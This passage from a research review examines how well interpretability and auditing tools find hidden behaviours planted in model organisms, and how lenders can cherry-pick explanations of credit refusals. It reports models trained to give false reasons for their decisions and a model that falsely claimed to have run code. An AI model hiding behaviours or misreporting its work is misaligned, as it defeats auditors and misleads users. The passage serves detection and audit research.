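One explanation for the difference is that planting a behaviour leaves marks that natural behaviour lacks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first five token positions j they computed

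δⱼ = average over texts of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

They converted δⱼ into words and also added it to the activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary", and adding δⱼ made the model respond to a request for a joke with baking instructions.

An agent that had these results and could question the model five times identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace of this kind.

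Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can predict better by always representing cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with its value from the original model. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting unrelated ones.

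Traces like these make an audit easy, since the agent only has to look for an active concept that has no source in the prompt. That strategy fails on the randomNum error because the names that together cause it, "max" and "min", are in the prompt.

### Descriptions without causes

The tools' outputs also seldom connect a cause with its effect. The CHIVE researchers checked the descriptions that the agent requested from the natural-language autoencoder for 479 true claims. They found only three claims (0.6%) for which any description stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the agent's own prediction improved the score in the table above by only 0.001.

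When the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions don't state a cause, the agent has to infer one from the concepts that appear together, and it can infer the wrong one. In one conversation about the streaming site Twitch, a user asked what goals streamers set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the agent had leaned towards the right answer.

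The tool helped in other cases, but mostly it made the agent more likely to predict no effect. The agent's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

### A different question

The results may also differ because the agents had different tasks. The agent in AuditBench had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas the agent in CHIVE already knew the behaviour and had to judge a proposed cause. A tool that reveals topics could help with the first task but not the second. Neither study gave its agents both tasks, so we can't tell from these studies whether the results differ because of the task or because of whether the behaviour was planted or natural.

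Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, help fill the gap by combining planted behaviour with a question about causes. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might use one to four of the ten facts in the prompt to decide whether to buy a car. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output for each, and had to predict that model's other decisions.

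The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a circuit-tracing tool gave no reliable improvement, even though the models were narrowly fine-tuned. This suggests that the tools in CHIVE may have failed at least partly because of the question. The comparison isn't exact, since Zhong and colleagues used a much smaller model and only sparse autoencoders appear in both studies.

For models trained to give no reasons, the agent's accuracy rose from 75.0% with the decisions alone to 77.9% with gradients and 79.7% with relevance patching, which is a gradient-based attribution method despite its name. Both methods helped the agent more with identifying which facts mattered than with finding the exact rule. Relevance patching raised the agent's score for naming the right facts from 61.6% to 78.4%.

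Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores to find the reason. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation in a fact's score was explained by whether the fact belonged to the hidden rule, and 3% by which fact it was. For the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%. So the logit lens mostly registered that the prompt mentioned a car's colour, whether or not the colour affected the decision.

When the model had learned to explain itself honestly, the agent reached 81.8% accuracy using the model's own reasons, compared with 79.4% using relevance patching. Accuracy fell to 73.1% when the agent relied on reasons from models trained to give false ones.

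Of the studies in this section, Pando comes closest to testing the input scores that auditors disagree about. Its results favour gradients over tools that read activations, but only for planted rules. CHIVE included no gradient method, so it can't show whether that advantage carries over to natural behaviour.

### How the planting affects the test

If narrow training makes tools look better than they are, more realistic training should make them look worse. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 61 small model organisms, which are models in which researchers have planted a behaviour in order to study it. The behaviours were harmless, such as recommending Italian food or bringing up submarines when the conversation turned to the military. The researchers planted each behaviour in seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions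 showed it about equally often. A tool's success still varied widely from version to version.

The behaviour was usually hard to identify when researchers had mixed it into a model's normal training data, or when a new model had learned it from the answers of a model that already had it. Activation oracles identified it 16.3% of the time in models that had learned from another model's answers and 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that odd training texts leave a signature that a model doesn't pick up when it learns only from another model's ordinary answers.

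Natural behaviour presumably also comes from broad training data, so this is some evidence that the usual tests overstate how well the tools work. But the behaviours in the harder models were also planted, and these models have only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the chat models people use. The ranking of the seven ways also changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model, so no single version can stand in for a natural case.

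Diluting the training data with unrelated texts isn't a dependable remedy either. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the traces. But when Szablewski and colleagues added one unrelated text for every relevant one, the results were mixed. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, the behaviour became harder to find in two, became easier to find in two and stayed about the same in four.

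Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in unrelated ways. In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, Tan, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested existing models with planted behaviours and found that they were worse at following instructions than the originals and had less consistent preferences. None stayed close to its original on every test, although most still did well on a standard test of knowledge.

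Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, often found damaged models harder to interpret. They retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on those that scored higher on the knowledge test (correlation 0.76).

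In a third set of models, with planted biases in medical reasoning, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. A related tool revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), and less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their ability to chat (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they mean one can't correct a result on planted behaviour just by assuming that natural behaviour is harder to interpret.

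Researchers don't yet agree on how to avoid the damage. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that adding harmless data restored consistency in models trained on politically slanted answers about economics. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to, because it made the model's written reasoning less like the original's in all six of their comparisons.

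### A method tried on both kinds of behaviour

The most direct way to find out whether a method's record carries over is to try it on both planted and natural behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a method that relies on how easily a model learns. The auditor fine-tunes the model on open examples of a suspected behaviour, but updates only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. The result is a ratio:

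R = score after training a fraction p / score after training all of them

The score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour afterwards. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, a small fraction should be enough and R should be high.

The method distinguished seven AuditBench models with planted behaviours from the model they were made from. The researchers also tested it on natural behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B. An earlier search had found prompts that made this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for the other two behaviours. The method also identified Gemma's tendency to express distress in long conversations, which two similar models don't share.

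This is encouraging, but it covers only two natural behaviours, both already known. The auditor has to suspect a behaviour before writing examples of it. The fraction that works also varies, and Gemma needed 15% to 25% in one experiment but 5% in another. Kane and colleagues didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

None of these studies tests heatmaps this way, although CHIVE's data would allow it. Each true claim identifies a part of the prompt that changed the model's behaviour when edited, and each false claim identifies a part that made little difference. A good attribution method should generally give higher scores to the parts identified by true claims, such as "max" and "min" in the randomNum prompt. The match would be imperfect, because a heatmap explains one output while CHIVE measures rates over 30 answers, and because some edits add text that a heatmap of the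 original prompt can't score.

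## What an auditor can report when explanations conflict

No study has yet shown which attribution method to trust on a model's natural behaviour, so whoever explains a decision has to choose one. This is often the company whose model made the decision. When several explanations are each correct on their own terms, the company can give the one that suits it best.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, so having several can help. But when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination, their interests are opposed, and the bank has no incentive to pick the explanation that would help the applicant contest the decision.

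### How much choice a company has

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, illustrate this freedom with one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. Eight of the algorithms they tried found a counterfactual, meaning an altered application that the model would approve. One algorithm changed only the applicant's other investments, another only the entry for a bank account, and a third all 14 features. They conclude that a lender could bring any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. But four of the features, including sex, appear only in the explanation that changes everything, which is weak evidence that they mattered. Changing only the applicant's sex would be a better test of whether it mattered.

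A single algorithm can also return many answers. For a common black-box model trained on the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant. Attribution scores also depend on choices, such as which group an applicant is compared with. In a toy example with two groups of applicants, the researchers calculated one applicant's SHAP scores twice, first against the applicant's own group and then against everyone. Almost all the attribution moved from one feature to the other.

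Goethals and colleagues describe several reasons why a company might use this freedom. It might want to hide discrimination or avoid blame for an accident. It might steer customers towards whatever earns it the most, or discourage unwanted applicants by suggesting changes they can't make, such as being a different age. These scenarios are hypothetical, but none of them requires a false explanation. Companies can also manipulate explanations outright.

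### What an auditor can detect

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under the rule that was supposed to decide which explanation to give. In their fictional example, a lender says it prefers explanations that change the fewest features. Its model would have approved a rejected woman if she had earned 10,000 more and worked two more years, or if she had been a man. The lender gives her the first explanation, even though the second changes only one feature.

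Whether an auditor can catch a company that secretly breaks its stated rule for choosing explanations depends on the rule and on the number of cases. Hinns and colleagues simulated a company that chose from ten counterfactuals for each person in a census dataset and secretly avoided any involving sex, relationship or marital status. When the company claimed to pick the counterfactual closest to the original, the auditor could see that it had passed over closer ones. When it claimed to pick the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no violations in the first ten cases, because many counterfactuals tied, but found eight in the first 100.

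The average quality of the explanations is no better as a warning sign. In each of 100 pairs of runs, one run could change any feature and the other couldn't change the sensitive ones. In 25 of them, the restricted run's explanations changed fewer features on average, so by that measure they looked better than the unrestricted run's.

A company can also generate all the explanations first and then announce a reasonable rule that favours the one it wants. An auditor with full access can rerun the stated procedure and confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but this doesn't show what else the company tried. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance, including the random seeds, and would like sectors such as banking to agree on common standards.

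An auditor who sees only the explanations can check very little, but can sometimes catch a company contradicting itself. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear model, but its explanations imply that being a man helps applicants with low incomes and harms those with high incomes. No linear model behaves like that, so either the model isn't linear or the explanations didn't come from it.

Bordt and colleagues think an auditor who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, since the company wouldn't choose an explanation that reveals it. But in some audits the auditor can't ignore the explanations, because the law requires the company to give them and the auditor has to say whether they are accurate.

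### What the law asks for

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give rejected applicants the reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and principal, according to the text reproduced by BankersOnline, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The regulation's sample refusal notices were still current in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*.

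*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, says lenders must describe the factors they actually considered or scored, and may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. They don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the commentary says that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

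No particular method is required. The commentary describes two acceptable ones for credit scoring systems, both of which pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark as its baseline, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The two baselines can rank the reasons differently. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for length of residence. If the averages near the pass mark are 18 and 25, the gaps are 8 and 5, so income comes first. If the averages for all applicants are 20 and 34, the gaps are 10 and 14, so length of residence comes first.

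Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points. In a model that multiplies its inputs, a factor has no separate points to compare with an average. The commentary on this section accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results, but doesn't discuss machine-learning models or explain how to judge similarity for them.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't specify an explanation method either.

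An auditor should check whether Article 86 already applied before treating a missing explanation as a breach. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Digital Omnibus amendments left it unchanged. But those amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, also extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, as COBALT reports. The European Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest date for Annex III systems, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Article 86 concerns those same systems, so the extension may also cover the right to an explanation.

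### Naming the method

If the law leaves the method open, regulators could at least require companies to name the one they used. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, propose this for medical devices. They trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They first trained only the final layer of each network, then the whole network, and compared the heatmaps from the two stages on 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

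They measured stability as the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in at least one, and calculated it with two methods related to GradCAM. The table also gives each network's AUC, a measure of how well it separates the categories, where 1 is perfect.

| Network | AUC | Stability with LayerCAM | Stability with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.998 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
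| DenseNet201 | 0.995 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.998 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 swap first and second place when the method changes, while ResNet50V2 is last both times. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which overstates the change. Their averages give tuberculosis more than half the weight, although it makes up 4% of the test images. In their image-by-image comparison, the LayerCAM gap between the top two networks is 0.019, which they class as negligible. In four of the five categories, the same network leads under both methods. InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 swap places only for pneumonia.

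Stronger evidence comes from a single network, InceptionV3, whose stability on COVID-19 images was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. A company could truthfully report only the first figure, so a claim that a model's explanations are "stable" means little unless the company also names the method. Even then, the figure doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

Elangovan and Ting want companies to specify the attribution method when they apply for approval. Regulators would check that hospitals receive explanations from the same method, and a change of method would require new validation. This would prevent a company from switching methods unnoticed after approval. But it wouldn't stop the company from trying several methods beforehand and naming the most flattering one, so the procedure also needs to be set before anyone sees the results.

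### A worked refusal

Suppose a lender's model calculates a risk score

score = u × h²

where u is the share of available credit that the applicant is using and h is an index of past late payments, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst record. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. An applicant with u = 1 and h = 1 scores 1, and the lender refuses the application.

This is the earlier example x₁ × x₂² with the variables renamed. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, Integrated Gradients gives u a third of the score and h two thirds, while Shapley values give each half.

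The auditor starts by writing down what the audit has to establish. "Why did the lender refuse?" is too vague, because it could mean at least two things:

- Which inputs, if reset to 0 one at a time, would reverse the decision?
- How far would each input have to fall, with the other unchanged, for the lender to approve?

The next step is the comparability check that Sarpong and Commey recommend before anyone reports a conflict. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values pass it here but still disagree, because they divide the interaction between u and h differently. The auditor can't answer either of their questions from either set of shares.

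The auditor therefore runs the model:

| u | h | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Approve |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Approve |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.504 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | Approve |

Resetting either input to 0 reverses the decision, so both are reasons for it. If only u changes, it has to fall to 0.5 to reverse the decision. If only h changes, it has to fall to just about 0.707, because h² has to reach 0.5. The auditor should round 0.707 down, because an applicant who followed advice to reach 0.71 would still be refused.

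Advice on what to change may therefore favour h, which needs the smaller drop, but a smaller change on the model's scale isn't necessarily easier for the applicant. Halving u might take one large repayment, while late payments could stay on the record for years. So the auditor should report both thresholds and let the applicant choose.

The finding that both inputs are reasons also depends on the baseline. Suppose the auditor had compared the applicant with a typical approved customer, with u = 0.6 and h = 0.7. Resetting u to 0.6 gives a score of 0.6, still a refusal, while resetting h to 0.7 gives 0.49, an approval, so only h reverses the decision by itself. A lender that chose its baseline after seeing these results could remove u from the list of reasons. An auditor who fixed the baseline beforehand can also report the second comparison if it gives a different answer.

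In a real audit, the formula would probably be hidden and there would be many more inputs. The auditor can still find the thresholds in a few runs if the score always rises with the input. The auditor tries the middle of the range, keeps the half that contains the change of decision, and repeats. Seven runs are enough to locate the threshold to within 0.01. If the score can rise and then fall, this search may miss other values at which the lender would approve, so the auditor should also test points spread across the whole range.

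### What goes in the record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, but they say it is not an agreed standard. The table applies the checklist to the refusal.

| Item | Entry for this case |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The lender's risk score for one applicant, with refusal above 0.5 |
| Features and display | Two separate inputs, u and h, with signed scores |
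| Baseline | 0 for both |
| Meaning of a missing feature | The auditor sets it to its baseline value |
| Path or order | Straight line for Integrated Gradients, both possible orders for Shapley values |
| Mathematical properties | Both methods are complete, and the removal scores are not |
| Approximation | None, since all results are exact |
| Sanity check | If the model ignored u, every method would give u a score of 0 |
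| Test of faithfulness or stability | Resetting either input to 0 reverses the decision |
| Known weaknesses | The inputs interact, so their shares depend on the method |

A complete entry can fit in one paragraph, as Sarpong and Commey show by filling in the checklist for SHAP scores from a credit-risk model. They warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71), so the scores understate the joint effect of the two.

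The checklist would make an attribution reproducible, but it has no item for methods that someone tried and left out. Hinns and colleagues' results suggest adding the date on which the auditor fixed the question and baseline, and a list of every method run. A dishonest company could still leave runs off the list, but in an independent audit the list would let readers see that the auditor hadn't reported results selectively.

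The record should also state the conflict that remains. Here, Integrated Gradients attributes a third of the score to u and Shapley values attribute half, because the two methods divide an interaction differently. The auditor's findings don't rely on either figure.

### A short answer for the applicant

One could object that an auditor who reports every conflict would make explanations less useful to the people they are for. Someone just refused credit probably doesn't want to read about baselines. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) cites user studies in which conflicting explanations confused people and lowered their trust in the system. The CFPB's advice about four reasons also favours brevity.

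The auditor should write a full record for the regulator, or for anyone who contests the decision, and a separate letter for the applicant. In this case the letter can be short. It can say that the lender refused the application because of the share of available credit in use and the record of late payments, and that it would approve the application if that share were 50% or less, or if the late-payment index were 0.70 or less, with everything else unchanged. The letter doesn't have to include how much each factor contributed, because the applicant can act on it without knowing that.

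Even a short letter should reflect a disagreement about the reasons themselves. If one reasonable baseline identifies both factors and another identifies only late payments, the letter should name both. Leaving one out risks omitting a principal reason, which Regulation B doesn't allow, while including it takes the applicant only a few seconds to read. With dozens of inputs the list could get long, and the auditor would need a rule for shortening it, again fixed in advance.

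The wording matters most when either of two factors would be enough for a refusal. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy and anyone with an income below 20,000, and an applicant has both. As with the two words of praise, the auditor has to reset both together to see that they matter. A letter that named only the bankruptcy would be accurate, but the applicant could wait years for it to leave the record, reapply, and be refused again because of income. The letter has to state that both must change.
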